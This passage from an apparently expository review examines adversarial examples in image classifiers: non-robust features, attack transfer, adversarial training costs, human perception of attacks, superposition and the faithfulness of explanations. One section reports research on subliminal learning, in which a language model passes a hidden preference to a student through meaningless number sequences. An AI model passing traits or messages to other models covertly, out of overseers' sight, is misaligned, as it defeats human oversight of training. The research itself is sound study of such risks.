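The 64.3% for the smallest budget is probably too high. If the attacked network only just classifies a photograph of a dog correctly, while the other four copies are confident about it, slightly weakening a pattern that all five share could make the first network misclassify the photograph and hardly change the others. The measure would then record a blind spot, even though the attack used a shared pattern. At a budget of 1 level most attacks fail, so the photographs on which they succeed are likely to include many such borderline cases. Crawford and colleagues think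 that the two kinds of attack lie on a continuum.

The results for SAM are better evidence that there are two separate weaknesses, because SAM greatly reduced the share of blind spots but did not make the shared patterns any harder to manipulate. The smallest change that shifted the other copies enough had an average $\ell_2$ size of 0.38 after both standard training and SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

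The extremes also respond differently to augmentation, the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes that most training procedures apply to photographs. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random changes to finished adversarial images and showed them to the attacked network again. Ordinary attacks, here with a budget of 16 levels, kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the correct answer.

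It makes sense that a blind spot is so fragile, because training on flipped and cropped photographs favours patterns that survive those changes, and no similar pressure makes an accident of the weights survive them. Some of the difference may also come from how the non-transferring images are made. The attack that produces them also strengthens the features of the correct class, which makes the network more likely to return to that class when the attack is disturbed.

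All five copies had the same design, training data and training method. If an attack shifts all of them, it does not exploit a quirk of one network, but it may still exploit something that only this method or dataset produces.

### A hidden signal that needs a shared starting point

Language models can also learn from data that look meaningless to people. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises it with an example in which a "teacher" model with an induced preference for owls writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained further on these numbers then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before, although the training data contain no mention of owls.

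This sounds like the fixed-target experiment, in which a network learned about frogs from pictures of dogs. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. In the image experiments, the second network started from its own random weights, and Ilyas and colleagues also obtained the effect with other network designs.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why language models should need the same starting weights. A student can recover the teacher's preference for owls from its numbers only if the student's internal structure links the two as the teacher's does. If training on similar data does not create that link, both models must get it from their shared starting weights. By this reasoning, separately trained image networks can learn from each other's perturbations because training on photographs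 creates similar links between perturbations and classes in each network. Non-robust features would then belong at least partly to the data, whereas the link between owls and numbers is mostly an accident of one set of weights.

More recent work shows that a common start helps a great deal but is not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) mainly tested a family of small language models that differ in known ways. It measured how much more probable the favoured animal became in each student than in control students, which learned from numbers without a hidden preference. The table shows the number of runs in which a student beat every control, and the median gain in those runs only.

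| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the 19% is far more than chance would produce. But the median gain of 0.8 points is tiny, and that median excludes the four runs in five that failed to beat the controls. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a hidden skill did not transfer between different base models. The teacher was very good at counting letters. After training on the teacher's unrelated answers, a student with a different base model scored 9.5% on the task, against 9.3% for its control.

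Some of the hidden signal comes from how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, the students in one family of models still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference. In another family they acquired only 5% to 36%. A person could have found the difference in frequencies by counting. Similarly, an invisible pattern in an image may be a simple statistic that nobody has thought to compute.

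### Does another training method find the same patterns?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* counts a feature as truly useful only if several kinds of training can use it. The paper compares ordinary training on labelled images with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond alike to two altered copies of one photograph and differently to other photographs. Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion training adds noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

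Each method learned from a set of rebuilt images, made by a version of the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used for their robust and non-robust datasets. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on its responses, this time with labels. They compared the result with what the same method achieves on the original photographs:

$$\text{relative usefulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy after learning from the rebuilt images}}{\text{accuracy after learning from the originals}}$$

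A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the four training methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.307. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

A score of 0.307 is low but still better than guessing. For a method with 80% accuracy on the original photographs, it corresponds to about 25% accuracy, while guessing would give 10% and a score of 0.125. The drop was steeper on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, the relative usefulness of non-robust features fell from 0.645 with ordinary training to 0.141 with a diffusion model.

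The test treats the two kinds of feature unequally. The procedure could change the starting picture without limit to make a robust image, so an image labelled "cat" ends up looking like a cat. To make a non-robust image, it could change the picture by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ distance, so an image labelled "cat" still shows a dog with a faint cat pattern on top. Training with labels rewards a network for using the faint pattern, because the visible dog doesn't predict the label. Without labels, that reward is gone, and the dog fills most of the picture. A low score may therefore show only that the pattern is faint.

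The non-robust images in the main test also came from a network trained with labels, which gives that kind of training an advantage. An appendix reverses this by taking the patterns from networks trained without labels. These images started from random noise, so they contained no dog or other object that could interfere with the patterns. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Patterns taken from | Learned with labels | Learned by contrastive learning | Learned by masked modelling | Learned by diffusion |
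|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked image modelling | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each method did best with its own patterns, although for masked modelling the lead was very small. The objection about the visible dog therefore doesn't refute the claim that these patterns depend on the training method. But the same figures are evidence against calling the patterns unreal. Contrastive learning's non-robust features were good enough for 60% accuracy, so the methods seem to find different useful patterns in the same photographs.

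The criterion is also too strict a test of whether a feature is "real". Flamingos are pink in the wild as well as in photographs. But contrastive learning commonly changes the colours of its training images at random, which teaches the network to pay little attention to colour, so a criterion that takes the worst of several methods would give pinkness a low score. Such a score shows only that some method fails to exploit a pattern, which may still exist in the world.

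How sharply the methods differ also depends on how they are compared. In one experiment, altering images to disrupt contrastive learning lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A second attack left out the random alterations and the extra layer that contrastive learning uses, and pushed the network's response as far as possible from its original value. This lowered accuracy to 33.2%, though an attack aimed directly at the classifier lowered it to 0.8%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* therefore describes the distinction between methods as "not absolute".

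Networks trained without labels are also fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked seven ImageNet networks trained without labels and one trained with them. The accuracy of the network trained with labels fell from 76.1% to an average of 34.5% across the attacks. The others started between 68.9% and 75.3% and ended between 32.1% and 40.5%. Most lost a somewhat smaller share of their accuracy, but all were easy to fool. If non-robust features are shortcuts, each of these training methods produces its own.

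### Can a dataset be free of non-robust features?

Standard training on the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues produced a fairly robust network, which seemed to show that fragility comes from the data. Later tests with stronger attacks weaken that conclusion. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, trained a network on it and attacked the network with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. It kept 42.2% accuracy at 3 levels but only 2.0% at 8, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* trained networks with all four methods on a robust dataset and attacked them with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks, at a budget of 4 levels. The network trained with labels kept 3.5% accuracy, and the worst of the four kept 0.2%.

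The network trained on the robust dataset had apparently still learned non-robust features, even though the images were supposed to contain none. Using their ensemble measure, Crawford and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten successful attacks at 8 levels used a blind spot. They also used this network to rebuild the images once more. The new images mostly looked like the pictures the procedure had started from, as they do when it copies the features of a standard network.

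Their explanation is that the features depend on both the dataset and how a network processes the images. The outline of a cat's ear is robust as a whole, but a network can detect it through many small fragments, each of which an attacker can erase. The robust dataset contains the whole ear and therefore the fragments too, and nothing in standard training favors the whole outline over the fragments. This fits Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's suggestion that many non-robust features are pieces of larger, visible patterns.

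Non-robust features depend on both the data and the network, so it is misleading to ask which of the two they belong to. The images must contain a pattern that predicts the label, and the network must compute it in a way that a small change to the image can disrupt.

### New photographs and damaged ones

Testing networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, helps show whether the patterns hold beyond the dataset in which a network found them. The network trained on fixed-target images did as well on it as on the old test set, while the accuracy of the network trained on random-target images fell by about 8 percentage points. For ordinary networks, accuracy on the new test set has a roughly linear relationship to accuracy on the old one, and Ilyas and colleagues report that both of their networks did better on the new set than this relationship predicts.

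This rules out that the patterns were flukes of the old test set. It is only weak evidence that they hold outside the dataset, because CIFAR-10.1 comes from the same large collection of tiny web images as CIFAR-10, with a selection method modelled on the original. If cats and dogs in that collection differ in some accidental way, such as in how the pictures were compressed, the difference would appear in both test sets.

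Medical images come from quite different equipment, so they show whether the effect is peculiar to web photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small scans and slides. On PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of nine kinds of tissue, a network trained only on the relabelled adversarial images reached 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of chest X-rays with two classes, it reached 81.62%, against 50% for guessing. (These figures average the accuracy over the classes, since some classes are much larger than others.)

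The patterns therefore exist in several kinds of image. But the 59.24% may overstate their usefulness, because the experiment used only random targets, which are susceptible to the leakage Goh found.

The researchers then damaged the test images with blur, noise, compression, contrast changes and similar effects, and compared networks given standard training with networks given adversarial training.

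| | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, damaged | OctMNIST (retinal scans), clean | OctMNIST, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.55% | 24.89% | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial training | 76.08% | 45.78% | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training lowered scores on clean images by 10 to 12 points and raised them on damaged images by 21 to 33. Networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to just above chance on the damaged images. A hospital that expects its scanners to vary therefore has a practical reason to avoid such features, even though they help when conditions stay the same. On PneumoniaMNIST, however, the network trained only on non-robust features did well even on damaged X-rays, and adversarial training did not give the best result.

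Damage to an image is a poor test of whether most of these patterns belong to the dataset rather than the tissue. The fine texture of cell nuclei may be a genuine sign of a certain tissue in every laboratory, and blur would still erase it. Adversarial training may help with noise simply because the network has been trained on altered images. The researchers acknowledge that they used only artificial damage and low-resolution images, and that training on similarly damaged images might have narrowed the gap.

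A better test would be to train a network on fixed-target images from one collection, then show it photographs of the same kinds of object from other cameras, places and years. The features it learned would still help only if they were patterns in the objects themselves rather than in the collection. None of these studies ran that test. There is strong evidence that separately trained networks share non-robust features, and that these features predict labels on new images from the same source. It is still unclear whether they help a network recognize cats in general.

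## Do networks trained to resist small changes use the features people use?

If networks differ from people mainly because they use non-robust features, a network trained not to use them should classify images more like people do. Researchers can test this with adversarial training, which trains a network on the small changes to each image that most mislead it. The resulting networks resemble people more in several respects. But they are less accurate, and their training doesn't stop them from using shortcuts that survive small changes.

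### What adversarial training changes

A program can compute how a network's "cat" score would change with each pixel value in a photograph of a cat and display the result as a picture. This picture looks like static for a network with standard training, but Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that it traces the animal's outline for an adversarially trained network. A simple form of the same effect appeared in Ilyas and colleagues' model with two clouds of points.

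Attacks on robust networks also look different. When allowed to make large enough changes, an attack on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network redraws the digit. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how PGD deletes part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4, and the middle-left of an 8 to make a 3. The altered images still contain some meaningless speckle.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues found that activation maximisation on robust networks produced recognisable patterns even without the usual penalties for unnatural images, so the penalties can't explain why these networks' pictures are recognisable. They also inverted the networks' representations, using the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used for their robust dataset. When they computed an image to match a robust network's response to a photograph,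 the image looked like that photograph, even when the procedure started from noise.

Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated pictures with one adversarially trained classifier. They started with a rough image and changed its pixels to raise the classifier's score for a class. On a standard network, the same steps amount to an adversarial attack and add only static, but on the robust network they produced recognisable animals and objects. The method could also fill in missing parts of a photograph. If generating images takes more knowledge than classifying them, as Freiesleben argued, a robust classifier has learned more of what people know about animals and objects than a standard one.

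Robust networks can also be a better starting point for new tasks. Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, retrained robust and standard ImageNet networks on other image collections. The robust networks often did better, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Their features therefore seem more general, though people couldn't necessarily name them.

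Most of this evidence consists of pictures that people find recognisable. If a picture computed for "cat" contains ears, ears raise the "cat" score, but the picture does not show how much the score for an ordinary photograph depends on ears.

### The cost in accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust networks with AutoAttack. In late 2020 it listed a network with standard training that classified none of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the attacker could change each colour value by 8 levels. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 44.04% correctly, and the best network classified 65.87% correctly. By the time *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard, the best result on the same test had risen to 75.28%. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so someone may have done better since.

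The table lists the most robust network on each of the leaderboard's four tests. For comparison, the last column gives the highest accuracy on unaltered images in the public rankings that Bunzel used for standard networks.

| Test | Under attack | Unaltered images | Best standard network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
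| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Better designs, rather than the lack of adversarial training, explain part of the gap between the last two columns. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with a standard one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 3.5 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ₂ budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A few robust networks beat the matching standard one, by at most 0.4 points.

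These matched losses may well be too small. Many of the standard accuracies come from the papers that first described each design, and the ImageNet ones come from an older training recipe. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks also had extra training data. A standard network with the same data and a modern recipe would probably score higher than the figure used in the comparison.

More computing power makes networks more robust, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on millions of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 and fitted curves to the results. Their best network was trained on 300 million such images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the fitted curves, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take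 about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their best network. This forecast deserves little confidence because it extrapolates across about nine powers of ten, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. But it suggests that making current networks bigger is a poor way to close the gap.

### Robust features that have nothing to do with cats

Adversarial training discourages only those features that an attacker can reverse with changes of the allowed size. Snow is still recognizable after such changes, so adversarial training would not push the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow to use features of the animal instead.

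The choice of norm also matters. A change of lighting can shift every colour value by far more than 8 levels, so a network that resists an 8-level attack may still fail when the lighting changes. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50s cope with variations in structure but not in colour.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 networks on 105 benchmarks, some of which measured how closely the networks' responses matched those of brains and people. On average, this match correlated only weakly with robustness under AutoAttack, which suggests that robustness is a poor guide to how closely a network resembles human vision.

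Robust networks also give confident answers to images in which no person would see anything. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that it saw, say, a cat. Repeating this gave them a sample of the images that the network confidently calls "cat". They measured how varied the sample was with the participation ratio:

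$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the sample along its $j$-th axis. If the images vary equally along 50 axes and not at all along the others, $d$ is 50. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, $d$ is about 10, while for a standard network's sample it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that $d$ was lower in the more robust ones. But even the most robust networks accepted images far more varied than the photographs. The images computed from these networks began to match human perception only for the few classes where $d$ came close to its value for photographs.

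The figures of 10 and 3,060 are not fully comparable. The 10 leaves out many drawings and damaged photographs that people would also call "cat". The network's samples also start from unrelated noise images, so if a small change to the noise is enough to produce a confident "cat", the samples keep most of the noise's variety. The 3,060 may therefore mainly reflect how close to pure noise an image can be when the network confidently calls it "cat", though that is still an error people do not make.

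### Attacks that change what people see

Several experiments show that adversarial changes can affect people's answers too, so the usual description of these changes as invisible to people is only roughly true. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and found that changes designed to fool networks could push human answers in the same direction. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) gave people more time to compare two altered versions of a photograph and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat, whether or not the photograph showed one. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. This is a slight bias in a forced choice, whereas such changes can make a standard network give a completely different answer.

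Attacks on robust networks have much larger effects on people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained ImageNet networks with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They attacked these networks with budgets of up to 30 and showed people the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations that changed the networks' answers also changed people's answers, while random alterations of size 30 had no effect on people.

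Two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, so an attack with a budget of 30 covers less than a quarter of the distance between them. But spread evenly over an image 224 pixels square, that budget changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is often visible. The finding is that a small but visible change, put in the right places, can make people see a different animal.

Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels. In a small study, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. In one example, people no longer agreed that the image showed a horse. The researchers estimate that people would label only about 90% of the whole attacked test set correctly, because the remaining images no longer fit their original labels. The network was wrong on 26% of the attacked images, so more than a third of the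 errors counted against it in the benchmark may be on images that people would also label differently now.

These experiments provide some of the best evidence that robust networks share features with people. To change a robust network's answer, an attacker has to alter the image in a way that the network treats as evidence for the new class, and people treat it as evidence too. Observers may imagine some of what they recognise in a picture computed from a network, but in these experiments people gave a different answer without knowing what the attack was meant to achieve.

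But the experiments also make it harder to separate human features from non-human ones. If a change of size 30 can reverse a person's answer, at least some of the features the person used were non-robust at that budget, so "robust" can't mean "used by people". Attacks on standard networks affect people's answers only slightly, and this effect is harder to interpret. People may be weakly sensitive to the same faint patterns as networks, or the attacks may leave faint traces of fur and ears that people can pick up when they have to choose. In either case, the difference between people and standard networks looks more like one of degree than a division into two sets of features. How large it seems depends on the budget, the viewing time and the question people are asked.

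### Features that interfere with one another

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the images. A rival account attributes them to superposition, in which a layer represents many features that overlap. An attacker could then change the network's reading of one feature by slightly changing many others.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a very small network. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, each standing for the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, $h$, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

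$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the hidden layer stores one feature. If most features are zero in any one example, they rarely interfere with each other, and the trained layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

With five equally important features and two dimensions, for example, the network can arrange the directions as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Before the ReLU and the bias $b$, the reconstruction of the first feature is then

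$$x_1+0.31x_2-0.81x_3-0.81x_4+0.31x_5$$

If every feature had its own dimension, the reading would be just $x_1$, and an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 could move it by 0.1. In the pentagon, the attacker can spread the same budget over all five features and move the reading by $0.1\times\sqrt{1+2(0.31)^2+2(0.81)^2}$, or about 0.158. The sum under the root is 2.5, the number of features per dimension.

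In the experiments, the toy network became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. If a real network stored whiskers in this way, an attacker could raise its whisker reading by adding faint traces of wheels, bricks and feathers, which together would look like static.

Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. They noted that if it does explain them, robust networks should also be less accurate, because they have to store fewer features, and easier to interpret. Attacks would transfer between networks if correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features alike.

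*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions, using toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced superposition, roughly halving the average interference between features. But the amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict.

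Their evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can directly measure superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, the method Gorton had applied to InceptionV1, on ResNet-18s of varying robustness. (The paper lists the layer widths of a ResNet-50, so it is unclear which design they used.) The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the result also fits a network that has simply stopped using non-robust features, since it too would have fewer features to reconstruct.

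They also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised it only to 128. The PGD increase is what one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once. But the one-step attack can also fool standard networks, so a successful attack does not seem to need many extra features.

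### Do robust networks drop non-robust features?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, from August 2026, tries to combine the two accounts. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. It tests this on the same toy network but divides the 100 features into two groups in advance. It multiplies 30 by 6 and calls them robust, and multiplies the other 70 by 0.2 and calls them non-robust.

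Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity. With standard training, the network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels, so adversarial training, and not just a lack of room, must have caused the loss at those levels.

However, the set-up makes this result hard to avoid. When each feature is zero 90% of the time, an average input has about three active robust features, each with a value of nearly 6. The attacker may change the input by 10% of the average input length, or about 1. A non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attacker can easily erase or fake it, and storing it helps the network little. The task also has no labels, so the 70 weak features do not predict a class and are not useful features in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not whether it operates in networks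 that classify photographs.

### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved closer to real classifiers. They began with a toy task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that does the squeezing, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network reads the scores of the original class and the target class, the best small attack is

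$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class according to how closely its direction lines up with the difference between the other two. PGD found almost the same changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the layer had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Transfer depended on whether separately trained networks arranged the classes in the same way. When the input numbers were independent, the arrangement differed between networks, and 5% of attacks transferred. When pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When a stronger pattern of correlations fixed the arrangement almost completely, 98% transferred.

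Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the directions of the classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

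The 0.89 correlation is less impressive than it looks because, in a layer with only two dimensions, there are few ways to move the response from "truck" towards "car", and the other scores have to change accordingly. That network also classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten units in the last hidden layer. Without the narrow layer, and with little pressure to keep the weights small, the correlation was 0.14. Stronger pressure on the weights raised it to 0.79, because the network then used only a few of its dimensions. Interference between classes therefore seems to explain few details of attacks on an ordinary ten-class network, though interference between features in earlier layers could still matter. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but is not necessary.

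### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that robust networks will be less accurate and easier to interpret, so these findings can't decide between them. Other tests could.

| Test | Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts | The superposition account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Give a network room to store every feature separately | It stays fragile, because the faint patterns still help | It becomes robust |
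| Remove non-robust patterns from the training images | It becomes robust | It stays fragile, because it still packs features together |
| Train a new network on attacked images with the attacker's labels | It learns to classify real images | It does so only if the interfering features also indicate the class |

The toy networks support the idea that networks are fragile because they store more features than they have units (superposition), but other evidence counts against this as the main cause. In Tsipras and colleagues' example with 101 input numbers, standard training produces a fragile classifier even without a hidden layer. Tsilivis and Kempe studied the limit of infinitely wide networks, which have no shortage of units, and still found useful, non-robust features.

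Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size. Without a measure of superposition in both kinds of network, this is only weak evidence against the superposition account. A narrow layer has to fit the same information into fewer units, but a deep, narrow network can have as many units in total as a shallow, wide one, and it may not need to hold every feature in every layer. The account therefore does not clearly predict that deep, narrow networks will be less robust.

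Networks trained on images with the non-robust patterns removed withstand some weak attacks but very few strong ones. They could still be fragile because of interference, or because they detect robust outlines through small fragments, as Crawford and colleagues suggest.

The fixed-target dataset provides the strongest evidence for Ilyas and colleagues' account. An attack might turn a dog into a "frog" by adding faint traces of wheels and bricks, which happen to overlap with "frog" in one network. A new network trained on such images would learn that wheels and bricks mean "frog" and fail on real frogs. But the networks in the experiment did much better than guessing on real images, so the attacks must have added something that real frogs have. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. That may be true, but if those combinations help identify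 real frogs, they are useful features of the images, and the two accounts largely agree.

Interference more naturally explains attacks that fool only one network. If two networks pack their features differently, a change that exploits the overlaps in one should have little effect on the other, which is how Nakkiran's non-transferring examples behave. To measure how much superposition contributes to ordinary attacks, researchers would have to vary it in a real image classifier without changing the data or the features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to do this.

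## What remains of explanations that name features?

A network's score for "cat" may depend partly on whiskers and partly on patterns that nobody has described, in proportions that nobody has measured. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the network's output depends on. "The network labeled this a cat because of the whiskers" is meaningful, so if the argument is right, it can't also be faithful.

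### The argument, premise by premise

Ilyas and colleagues state their conclusion in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Networks with standard training rely on non-robust features.
2. Non-robust features mean nothing to people.
3. A faithful explanation reports every feature that the network relies on.
4. An explanation that includes features that mean nothing to people is not meaningful to people.

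They also claim that methods favouring natural-looking pictures, for example by smoothing them, hide features the network uses (claim 5).

Premise 1 is true to some extent, as the fixed-target experiment showed, but non-robust features may contribute very little to the network's answer for a particular photograph. A successful attack doesn't show how much they contributed, because it may have found a blind spot that did not affect the original answer.

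Premise 2 conflates seeing a feature with understanding it. If the cat photographs in a collection are slightly brighter than the dog photographs, no one will notice by looking at a single picture, but anyone can understand the difference once it is described. Most non-robust features are meaningless today because nobody has found a description of them, though people may eventually find descriptions for some.

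Premise 3 is too demanding. Freiesleben and König point out that networks can be as complex as their designers like, while explanations have to be simple, so no explanation will be faithful to every aspect of a network. A doctor who says that smoking caused a patient's cancer has said something true without listing every cause. An incomplete explanation becomes unfaithful when it implies that nothing important is missing.

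Premise 4 fails for mixed explanations, such as "About half of the score came from the ears and whiskers, and the rest from patterns we can't describe." This explanation is meaningful, and a listener can use it to decide how far to trust the network.

The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that an explanation naming only parts of the animal is probably incomplete, by an unknown amount. This still matters, because people who hear "whiskers" usually assume that they have heard most of the explanation.

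The claim about pictures holds up better. With a penalty for unnatural images, activation maximisation finds the natural-looking image that most excites a unit, which may not be the image that excites it most overall. Freiesleben and König would defend some such restriction, because they argue that a network's responses to images unlike any in its training data reveal little about how it works where it is competent, and an image computed without one is very unlike a photograph. But a penalty on fine detail doesn't distinguish patterns that never occur in photographs from patterns that occur in all of them too faintly to see. Ilyas and colleagues infer that whether explanations can be both meaningful and faithful depends on how the network was trained. Robust networks support this, since the images computed from them are recognisable without any penalty.

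### "It said cat because of the whiskers"

Two invented networks classify the same photograph of a cat. In each, the margin by which "cat" beats "dog" is the sum of three feature values, each multiplied by its weight. In network A, the whisker feature has a value of 3 and a weight of 1, while a faint pattern has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 10. Network B gives whiskers and ears little weight and relies on a different faint pattern, with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 10.

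| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the whiskers | 3 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of the ears | 2 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of the faint pattern | 1 | 5 |
| Margin for "cat" | 6 | 6 |
| Margin with the whiskers painted out | 3 | 5.5 |
| Margin after an attack lowers the faint pattern's value by 0.8 | −2 | −2 |

"Because of the whiskers" is a fair explanation of network A's answer but a bad one of network B's. There are three common ways to check such an explanation.

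A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by its importance to the output. What "importance" means depends on the method. Duede describes gradient saliency, which computes how fast the network's error changes as each input value changes. Applied to the margin in network A, a gradient gives the faint pattern ten times the importance of the whiskers, because it measures weights and ignores values. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead passes the score back down through the network in proportion to what each unit contributed:

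$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to unit $j$. In network A, this assigns a relevance of 3 to the whiskers, 2 to the ears and 1 to the faint pattern. The two maps of this network are both correct, but they differ because one shows what could change the answer most easily and the other shows what produced it.

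Both kinds of map show where something important is, but not what it is. A bright patch over the cat's muzzle could reflect the whiskers, the fur behind them or speckle in the same pixels. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, gives an example from an Atari pinball game. A relevance map for a network with excellent scores assigned no relevance to the flippers. Only further analysis revealed that the network was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch. Such nudging would probably have ended the game on a real machine.

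Freiesleben and König also object that researchers often judge heat maps by whether they highlight what a person would look at. A method chosen that way will tend to highlight whiskers whether or not the network used them. In their terms, it gives a justification, meaning a good reason for the answer, when the purpose was to find the actual reason.

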